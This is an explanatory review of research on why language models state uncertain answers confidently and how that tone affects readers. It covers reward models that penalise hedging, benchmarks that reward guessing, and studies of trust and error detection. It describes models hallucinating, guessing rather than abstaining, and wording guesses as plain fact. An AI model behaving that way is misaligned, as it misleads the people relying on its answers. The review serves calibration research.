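When a model gives different answers to the same question but states each one flatly, its wording doesn't reflect its uncertainty. The best-documented possible cause is training on human preferences. If the reward model gives hedged answers low scores, the language model will learn to drop its hedges, including the ones readers need.

### The penalty for hedging

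Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a penalty on hedging in an openly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about countries' capitals, with responses that opened in 30 common ways, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, ones that emphasized certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86.

In a typical reward model, the difference between two scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ gives the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer:

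$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If this holds for OpenAssistant's reward model, the average scores imply that people would choose a plain opening over a hedged one 99.7 per cent of the time, and over a boosted one 96 per cent of the time. A language model trained on these scores should stop hedging, but the scores give it no incentive to start saying "definitely". That fits the plain assertions Yona and colleagues found in 2024.

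The preferences in the training data were much weaker. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets behind the reward model and found hedges in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95 against 2.72 per cent). In direct comparisons, hedged and boosted texts both did about 9 per cent worse than plain ones, and hedged texts did 8 per cent worse than boosted ones. So annotators seem to have mildly favoured plain wording and liked hedged wording least. The reward model apparently amplified this mild preference into a near certainty. The two results aren't quite comparable, though, because the texts in the datasets also differed in content.

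Because the answers differed in content, it is hard to blame the annotators' taste. Zhou and colleagues also tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions. Answers with boosters were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for answers with hedges. An annotator who rejects a hedged answer may be rejecting it because it is wrong.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and adding only "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They tested five reward models on questions of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. One was the OpenAssistant model again, and the other four were newer, including the top model in a major ranking. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five tended to score a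 plain wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the right answer also made them less accurate at telling it from a wrong one, by 22.6 per cent on average.

A reward model has some reason to penalise hedging. If hedged answers are wrong more often, a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones will make better predictions by treating a hedge as a sign of error. This becomes a problem when a language model is trained on those scores, because it can avoid the penalty by deleting the hedge without getting any more answers right.

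Fein and colleagues also showed that the penalty is partly separate from what the reward model can tell about correctness. They averaged its internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text) for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each new activation $h$:

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

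After this change, the reward models still favoured plain wording on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, but favoured the hedged version where they had ranked a wrong answer first. So they already had some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but the general penalty had masked it. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 per cent.

Language models may pick up the penalty when they are trained on preferences. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 from successive stages of training. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers used more hedges than boosters, while the version trained on preferences used more boosters than hedges. The change therefore appeared at the preference stage, at least in one old family of models. Most of the prompts asked for some expression of certainty, which may be why boosters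 increased even though the reward model scored plain statements highest. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues corrected the penalty and then trained a language model on the new scores.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether stated confidence affects reward models' scores. They attached random confidence ratings, either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10 out of 10, to copies of the same answer. Reward models favoured the copy with the higher rating, even when people had rejected the answer. The researchers then retrained a reward model to favour high ratings on preferred answers and low ratings on rejected ones, and used it to train Llama3-8B. On school mathematics problems, calibration error was 6.44 percentage points lower than with ordinary preference training, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Asking for confidence ratings during training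 while keeping the original reward model didn't work as well, so the improvement depended on correcting the reward.

There is fairly direct evidence that biased rewards cause some of the excess in models' stated confidence. For hedges, the evidence covers each step separately. Reward models give hedged answers lower scores, and models trained on preferences hedge less.

### Tests that reward guessing

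A second explanation concerns how developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a guess has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{guess:}\quad & p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p\\
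\text{"I don't know":}\quad & 0
\end{aligned}$$

When a benchmark gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing has the higher expected score if there is any chance of being right. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 questions out of 100. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of them right and scores 76, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard even though it made 24 errors and the first model made none.

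If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, the expected score of a guess becomes $p-k(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $k/(1+k)$. Suppose a model's chance of being right about Almaty were 0.55, the same as its intrinsic confidence. With a penalty of one point, it should still guess, because guessing would gain 0.10 points on average. With a penalty of three points, guessing would lose 0.80 points on average, so "I don't know" would be the better answer.

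Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, also explain why models have wrong answers to give in the first place. They imagine a classifier that sorts statements into valid and false ones, and calls a statement valid if the language model gives it a high enough probability. If there are $|V|$ valid statements and $|E|$ plausible false ones, then

$$\text{error rate of the model} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{error rate of the classifier}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

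where $\delta$ measures a form of miscalibration that they expect to be small in a base model. The classifier's test is half valid statements and half false ones, so its error rate is about one half when it can't tell them apart. Each person has one birthday and 364 plausible wrong ones, which makes the second term tiny. For birthdays that a model has no way of knowing, the bound is therefore close to 1. A related result is that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

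The paper's opening example shows the combined result. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, and perhaps why they give an exact date instead of "sometime in autumn". It doesn't explain why they leave out hedges. "I think it's Almaty" and "It's Almaty" get the same mark if the grader checks only the city, so both have an expected score of $p$. Since such grading neither rewards nor penalises hedging, a small penalty for hedging from a reward model could be enough to make a model state its answers plainly.

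The expected scores are simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. The argument doesn't measure how strongly test scores shape the training of real models, which remains uncertain. Vempala, a co-author, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge, objects that the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that others had noticed the flaw in right-or-wrong grading. Their more distinctive claim is that extra tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks still penalize "I don't know".

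Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, provide some evidence that models respond to a change in the payoffs. They trained a model to write a special marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is $q$, using the marker pays when

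$$3.5q > 5q-2(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is below about 0.57. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38 to 59 per cent. Accuracy also rose, from 18 to 29 per cent, though some of that gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers in the required format. The experiment shows that a reward for admitting doubt can produce more of it. It can't show that ordinary grading was what had suppressed the doubt before.

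### *The Polite Liar*

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that training leads language models to produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Frankfurt's liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while his bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression. According to DeVilling, people who rate answers prefer fluent and complete ones to admissions of ignorance, and reward models learn that preference. Because the reward depends on fluency, helpfulness and tone rather than truth, language models learn to assert things whether or not they have grounds to, even though no one intends to deceive. DeVilling adds that better calibration wouldn't solve this, because a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities can still word every answer as a plain fact.

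Researchers have tested some of these premises. Reward models do penalise hedges, and preference training raised stated confidence in the models that Leng and colleagues tested. The premise about raters has weaker support, because the differences Zhou and colleagues found in the datasets were small and could partly reflect the quality of the answers. DeVilling also cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to medical questions over those of physicians. Nobody separately assessed the accuracy of the answers, so the study doesn't establish that evaluators preferred the chatbot's answers for their style rather than their content.

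The reward used to train models probably depends partly on truth. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often scored right answers above wrong ones. Leng and colleagues found that ordinary preference training generally made models more accurate even as their calibration got worse, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which such training made models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions less often. A reward that favours true answers but also penalises hedges would still produce overconfident models.

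DeVilling describes the paper as conceptual and its examples as illustrations. It proposes to compare how assertive an output is with how much evidence supports it:

$$\Phi=\frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

A value well above 1 would indicate overreach. DeVilling concedes that nobody has a settled way to measure evidence support. The formula also compares averages, which can hide mismatches on individual claims. A model that always sounds 0.7 sure, and has evidence worth 1.0 for half its claims and 0.4 for the rest, would get a perfect 1.

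### Confidence in its own answers

The chat format may add to the problem. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked models how likely an answer was to be correct, varying only whether the answer appeared in the model's own previous reply or in the user's message. They tested six openly available models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and later repeated the test on GPT-5.2. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked if the answer was correct, a percentage the model gave, and the model's choice from seven labels between "very low" and "very high", converted to numbers.

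| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in own answer, average of six models | Range across the six | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.0–31.2 | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 1.5–35.4 | 11.2 points |
| Verbal label | 26.8 points | 2.5–46.1 | 22.2 points |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the average for verbal labels, but the effect varies widely between models. On that measure, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own answers only 2.5 points more, while Qwen3 30B gave its own 46.1 points more.

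The researchers supplied the model's "own" answers by placing each of the four options in its reply in turn, so three of the four were wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model trusts an answer because it would have produced that answer only if it were confident. If so, the trust depends on where the answer appears, since the model produced none of these. The wording of the prompts also differed slightly, which may explain some of the gap. For the percentage, one prompt used "your answer" and the other "the answer", and the second also introduced the question as one that came "with answer".

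Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this result with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. But the prompts didn't say that the user believed the answer. A model could assign lower confidence to an unattributed answer than to its own and still switch to that answer when a user insists on it.

The remedy is to show the model its answer as part of the user's message before asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this reduced calibration error by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 on the three measures, in the order of the table. Some of that improvement was almost guaranteed, because confidence was so inflated that anything lowering it across the board would improve calibration, even without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. Only one option in four is right, so confidence in the four should add up to 100 per cent. Instead, the totals ranged from about 198 to 315 per cent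 when the answers were presented as the model's own, and from 135 to 243 per cent when they were presented as the user's.

The effect also appeared on questions without listed options. On school mathematics problems, for example, models gave their own answers 10 to 20 points more confidence on average, and moving the answer to the user's message reduced calibration error by 0.08 to 0.14.

Ownership is unlikely to be the main cause of overconfidence, because the chat format added less than 3 points to the calibration error of answer probabilities on MMLU, compared with 13 for instruction tuning. Neither explains all of the overconfidence, since even base models had an average calibration error of 0.39 when asked for a percentage. The study measured confidence only after the answer was in place. Its results may be relevant to explanations that a model writes after answering, because the model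 is then building on its own earlier text, but the study didn't measure the tone of any explanations.

### From internal doubt to words

If training suppresses hedges without removing the doubt behind them, being unsure and sounding unsure should differ inside the model. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They prompted the models to express uncertainty in short answers to factual questions, and an LLM judge scored how unsure each answer sounded.

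They then compared the models' activations at the end of the questions, before any answer. For each layer (one of the successive stages of computation in the model), they subtracted the average activation for the questions that had led to the surest-sounding answers from the average for those that had led to the least sure. The result is a direction $r$, much like the one that Fein and colleagues found in reward models. To test whether it affects wording, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote:

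$$h \leftarrow h+\alpha r$$

Positive values of $\alpha$ made the answers sound less sure, and negative values made them sound surer. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on two other sets. These results are causal evidence that the direction influences tone. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that a single direction governs tone, because other directions might influence it too. The two groups of questions probably also differed in difficulty, so the direction could carry information about difficulty too.

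How unsure the models sounded was only moderately correlated with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. The correlation averaged 0.34 for Llama and 0.28 for Mistral. Refusals partly explain why it wasn't stronger. A model that says "I don't know" every time sounds as unsure as possible, but its semantic entropy is low because all its answers mean the same thing. Llama refused 43 per cent of questions on PopQA, where the correlation was only 0.05, and 5 per cent on TriviaQA, where it was 0.59. The averages therefore exaggerate the gap between a model's uncertainty and its wording, but the gap is real, since many wrong answers combined high entropy with a confident tone.

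Ji and colleagues next used the direction to bring each model's wording closer to its semantic entropy:

| | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answers | 32.4% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| All wrong answers | 32.4% | 25.7% | 46.9% | 35.4% |
| Right answers | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Refusals | 19.1% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |

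Confident errors fell by about a third in both models, while right answers fell by only about two percentage points. But most of the reduction came from refusals. In Llama, confident errors fell by 10.1 points, 6.7 because the model gave fewer wrong answers and 3.4 because it gave some wrong answers in a less confident tone. The "before" figures also count every wrong answer as confident, so the steering may have reduced confident errors by less than the table shows.

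Guo and colleagues investigated where training changes a model when it learns to report its confidence. Besides the marker experiment, they trained a model to end its response with a confidence score $p$ between 0 and 1. The reward was $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2 = 2qp-p^2$$

which is highest when $p=q$. The model therefore does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. After training, its calibration error was 0.049, down from 0.383, and its accuracy had hardly changed (35.8 per cent, up from 34.5). It hadn't just learned to give a low number every time. Always stating 0.358 would have produced a Brier score of 0.23, and the trained model scored 0.166.

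The training mostly changed the model's predictions for the token that gives the confidence score, and left its predictions for the reasoning before that token largely unchanged. Guo and colleagues also compared the activations at that token before and after training, and found that their geometry was nearly the same in every layer. They then translated the late-layer activations into the digits that the model was about to write. Before training, the numbers were high for right and wrong answers alike. After training, wrong answers led to low numbers much more often. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had a weak signal of its own reliability, and that training mainly improved the last step, turning that signal into a number.

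That fits the idea that overconfidence is partly a failure to express uncertainty, but the evidence is indirect. Small changes in the activations could affect confidence while barely changing their overall geometry. The researchers also intervened on the activation at a single token, but they call those results "suggestive rather than definitive".

Teaching the model to mark doubt during its reasoning had a deeper effect. Activations in the late layers moved progressively away from the original model's, and predictions changed for the words around the marker as well as the marker itself. Hedging in the middle of an explanation may therefore require more than a better final step. However, the marker is an artificial signal, and Guo and colleagues didn't test ordinary hedges such as "perhaps".

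## What does a confident explanation do to its readers?

People tend to believe a confident speaker until they learn that the speaker makes mistakes. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with two experiments on court testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, and Jarrett (2007) describes them in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. The students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one, except in the two versions where the witness got the time of a thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half. In those versions, they found the sure witness less credible.

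In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unconfident one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy when they have no other information, but stop doing so once they have evidence of how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts.

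Someone who reads a model's confident answer often gets no such evidence. If nobody tells a reader that Almaty is no longer the capital of Kazakhstan, the error costs the model no credibility. Zhou and colleagues measured how much difference an opening phrase makes in that situation, by recording how many people relied on answers introduced in different ways:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
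|---|---|
| I am certain it's | 96% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's | 8% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |

All these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase. If so, the difference between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" is four people. The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. But the task was simulated trivia with no real model outputs, and a real explanation also gives readers reasons to consider.

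### The gap between readers and models

Steyvers and colleagues used real explanations to compare readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by its probabilities. They define the calibration gap as how much less closely readers' confidence matches the model's accuracy than the model's own confidence does. The discrimination gap is how much worse readers' confidence is than the model's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

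In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o-mini answered short-answer trivia questions. In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers used those ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's intrinsic confidence.

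| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's intrinsic confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUROC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's intrinsic confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
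| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models.

The calibration gap is less consistent. It is 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, where readers were mostly too confident, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper describes the model's calibration error as much lower than the readers' in every case, which overstates the difference for GPT-4o-mini.

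The choice of questions may explain some of the readers' overconfidence, as it can with models. The researchers wanted a range of confidence levels, so they included an unusually high share of questions that the model was unsure about. GPT-4o-mini was right on 63 per cent of the selected questions, compared with 85 per cent of the larger sample they came from. A reader who gave every answer the model's usual 85 per cent chance of being right would therefore have been overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions can't explain the overconfidence of PaLM 2's readers, because that model was right about half the time on both the selected questions and the full set.

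### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment, each reader got hedged, moderate and confident versions of the explanations at random. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, so no reader saw a full set of matched explanations. For GPT-3.5, a match was "not sure" when intrinsic confidence was 0.65 or below, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that.

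By this method, matched wording closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o-mini and a third for PaLM 2. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. For GPT-3.5, the average across all the thresholds they tried was an AUROC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, a little over half of the improvement in the table. Since that average includes some thresholds nobody would choose, sensible thresholds chosen in advance would probably have done better.

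The hedged explanations differed in content as well as tone, because the prompt asked the model to explain why it was not sure, which required it to come up with reasons for doubt. For one physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure about A, the correct option, and then concluded that the correct answer was D.

A further experiment with 81 people dealt with most of this problem. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to rewrite their own ordinary explanations as if they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. The sample rewrites keep the original reasons almost word for word. With matched wording, readers' AUROC was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2, so changing the tone alone seems to produce most of the improvement.

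Matched wording helped people judge the model better, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. A reader who learns that "Almaty" is doubtful still has to know that the answer is Astana, and these readers mostly didn't know the answers. Someone who could look up the doubtful answers might benefit much more.

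### Longer explanations

The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with no reasons.

Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affects confidence as if it doesn't.

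The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the Bayes factor modestly favours no difference. Both figures are low partly because they include all the explanations whose tone didn't match the model's confidence. Even so, readers should have done better with the reasons if the reasons had been informative. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy.

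Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at this. For GPT-3.5, readers who expected to answer more than half the questions on a topic correctly had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

While these experiments concerned whether the answer was right, *Critical or Compliant* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice faulty reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step rationale and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

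The researchers started with rationales written by GPT-4V that two people had checked for errors. They left some error-free and altered others by removing an important step, making a step contradict an earlier one, or adding a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. They varied the tone independently of the errors, using words such as "might" and "seems" to sound tentative, "likely" and "suggests" to sound moderately confident, and "definitely" and "clear" to sound confident. These substitutions barely changed the length.

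| Version of the rationale | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| Hedged tone | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral tone | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident tone | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone made readers less likely to report an error than a neutral tone did. In the researchers' statistical model, the effect was −0.49 in log-odds, which would reduce a 50 per cent chance of reporting an error to 38 per cent. The raw reporting rate fell less, from 47.0 to 40.5 per cent. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

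The results don't fully establish Park and colleagues' interpretation of this, which is that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. The figures for the three tones average 46 per cent, which is close to the average for all four kinds of rationale (47.6 per cent) and well below the average for the three faulty kinds (58.2 per cent), so they almost certainly include the clean rationales. Some of the drop could therefore come from readers raising fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But the researchers report that tone had the largest effect for missing steps, so a confident tone probably did make readers overlook some real faults.

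Missing steps were the hardest errors to find. The Almaty explanation relies on the false premise that a capital is always the largest city, but never states it, and nothing prompts readers to look for it. A contradiction is easier to notice because readers can compare the two statements. Some readers may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to count as an error. When the researchers used GPT-5.2 to check explanations from six models, missing steps were also the most common error it found.

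Whether the verdict was right by the standard of the moral benchmark made more difference than tone:

| Rationale | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict was wrong, readers reported errors 17 to 27 percentage points more often, and the increase was about as large for clean rationales as for faulty ones. So readers seem to have become more willing to report an error without getting better at recognising one. This may be reasonable, because someone who is sure that a verdict is wrong can infer that the reasoning is flawed, even if they can't say how.

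Readers who missed an error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, nearly the same as for clean rationales. Those who reported it gave 3.30 and 1.99. Noticing an error may have reduced trust, but people who already disliked the verdict or distrusted the system may also have looked harder for mistakes. The researchers didn't control who noticed, so the study can't separate these two explanations.

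### Do explanations persuade people of wrong answers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates who had studied science and mathematics but would struggle with problems from the Indian Institutes of Technology's entrance exam. Each person saw eight such problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

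Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments both for and against it. The last column of the table is the difference between the two reported rates, and larger values mean people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

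| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct, and that only arguments for and against help them tell the difference. Their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw nothing, and almost the same share of wrong ones. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against, and both groups judged correctly 60.4 per cent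 of the time.

The claim fits one-sided arguments better. Acceptance rose by nearly 14 points for right answers and by 4 for wrong ones, though the 4-point rise is too small to mean much. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so a 7-point difference between two groups, such as the drop in accepted wrong answers when people saw both sides, could easily be chance. The gain in accepted right answers with a trace is about twice as large and somewhat less likely to be chance, but the paper reports no significance tests for any of these comparisons.

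The paper also measures "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This was highest with no explanation, at 47.3 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent with a one-sided argument, 41.9 per cent with a trace and 40.9 per cent with both sides. Yet the paper says that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust. The researchers attribute the high figure in the group without explanations to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, but everyone in the study had limited knowledge, and explanations seem to have helped them a little.

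Showing arguments for and against an answer is still useful if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Showing people both sides instead of a one-sided argument lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6 points. The drawback is that the model must argue against every answer, even a correct one. In the paper's example, the answer to a calculus problem is right, and the case against it lists mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting to halve a result. A reader who can't follow the calculation can't tell such an objection from a valid one.

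People were poor judges of what helped them. They found 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer, but only 56.5 per cent of the traces. DeepSeek-V3, a different model, had written the arguments from the question and R1's answer, without seeing R1's reasoning. The arguments could match that reasoning only by coincidence or because there was one obvious way to solve the problem.

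People accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they didn't. The reported percentages imply that about 45 per cent of the answers with helpful traces were wrong, compared with 56 per cent of the others. An unhelpful trace is therefore a slight reason to doubt an answer, but people reacted to it much more strongly than that difference justified.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because its explanations also differed in length, content and authorship. A raw trace may include remarks such as "But wait", and an argument against an answer naturally contains words like "might". Such wording could have made readers more cautious, but so could the objections themselves.

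### Hedges and inconsistencies as warnings

The wording of a hedge may matter as well as its strength. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its responses included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system. The researchers recommend testing such wording on users before deploying models at scale.

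First-person hedges also make clear whose uncertainty they describe. "It may be Almaty" could mean that the model is unsure or that the sources disagree, whereas "I'm not sure" can only mean that the speaker is unsure. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the hedged explanations also began in the first person, and they strongly affected perceived confidence.

An explanation can make readers more cautious even when it contains no hedges. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, varying whether answers came with explanations, sources and inconsistencies. According to a summary by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, but sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

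In an inconsistent version of the Almaty explanation, the model might mention that the government moved to Astana in 1997 and still conclude that Almaty is the capital. Readers can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about Kazakhstan. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that readers notice contradictions much more often than missing steps. A model that makes its explanations more consistent could therefore remove a useful warning without correcting the answer. The original Almaty explanation is already consistent, so it gives readers no such warning.

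### Why the effects of tone differ between studies

Tone strongly affected perceived confidence in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, but had no significant effect on agreement or trust in the study by Park and colleagues. The most likely reason is that people in the two studies had different amounts of knowledge to rely on. Most people can't answer a professional-level exam question, so they have little besides the explanation to judge the answer by. But nearly everyone has an opinion about whether a behaviour is acceptable, and the word "clearly" in a model's reasoning is unlikely to change it.

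The same difference appears within the study by Palod and colleagues. People who said they couldn't solve a problem judged correctly 47 per cent of the time with no explanation and 59 per cent with a trace. Those who said they knew the answer judged correctly 80 per cent of the time with no explanation, but only 64 per cent with a trace and 62 per cent with arguments for and against. The explanations may have led some of them to abandon correct judgments. But the researchers had recruited people who would seldom know the answer, so this group probably made few judgments.

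The placement of the hedges could also explain some of the difference. Readers see "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" first, and it is directly about the answer. The hedges in the moral rationales were single words spread over several steps, and a reader could easily take "he seems upset" as a comment on the picture.

None of these readers had much to lose. Palod and colleagues offered up to $2 for correct judgments on top of $3 for taking part, while the other two studies paid people for their time. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine would have more reason to check the answer and might be less influenced by its tone. But they might also be more anxious for a definite answer, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

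The studies also used "trust" to mean different things. Park and colleagues asked people whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments, but didn't then require them to let it make any. Steyvers and colleagues asked people both to estimate whether the model was right and to choose an answer, and matched wording improved the estimates but not the choices. Whether the wording appeared to help therefore depended on which of the two was measured.

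People who use a model regularly may respond differently. Each person in the moral study read only one explanation, so they could not learn how often the system's confidence was justified. The witnesses in the courtroom experiments lost credibility only after their mistakes were exposed. Regular users might similarly learn to discount a confident tone, but mainly on subjects where they find out that the model was wrong.

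## How does tone distort the evaluation of models?

A grader who can't tell whether an answer is right may judge it by how sure it sounds. A model that hedges more can then rank below a less accurate one.

Suppose model A is right on 70 questions out of 100 and model B on 65. The grader can check 60 of the questions, on which A is right 42 times and B 39 times. On the other 40, the grader accepts every explanation that sounds confident and rejects every one that hedges. A hedges on 15 of these and B on none.

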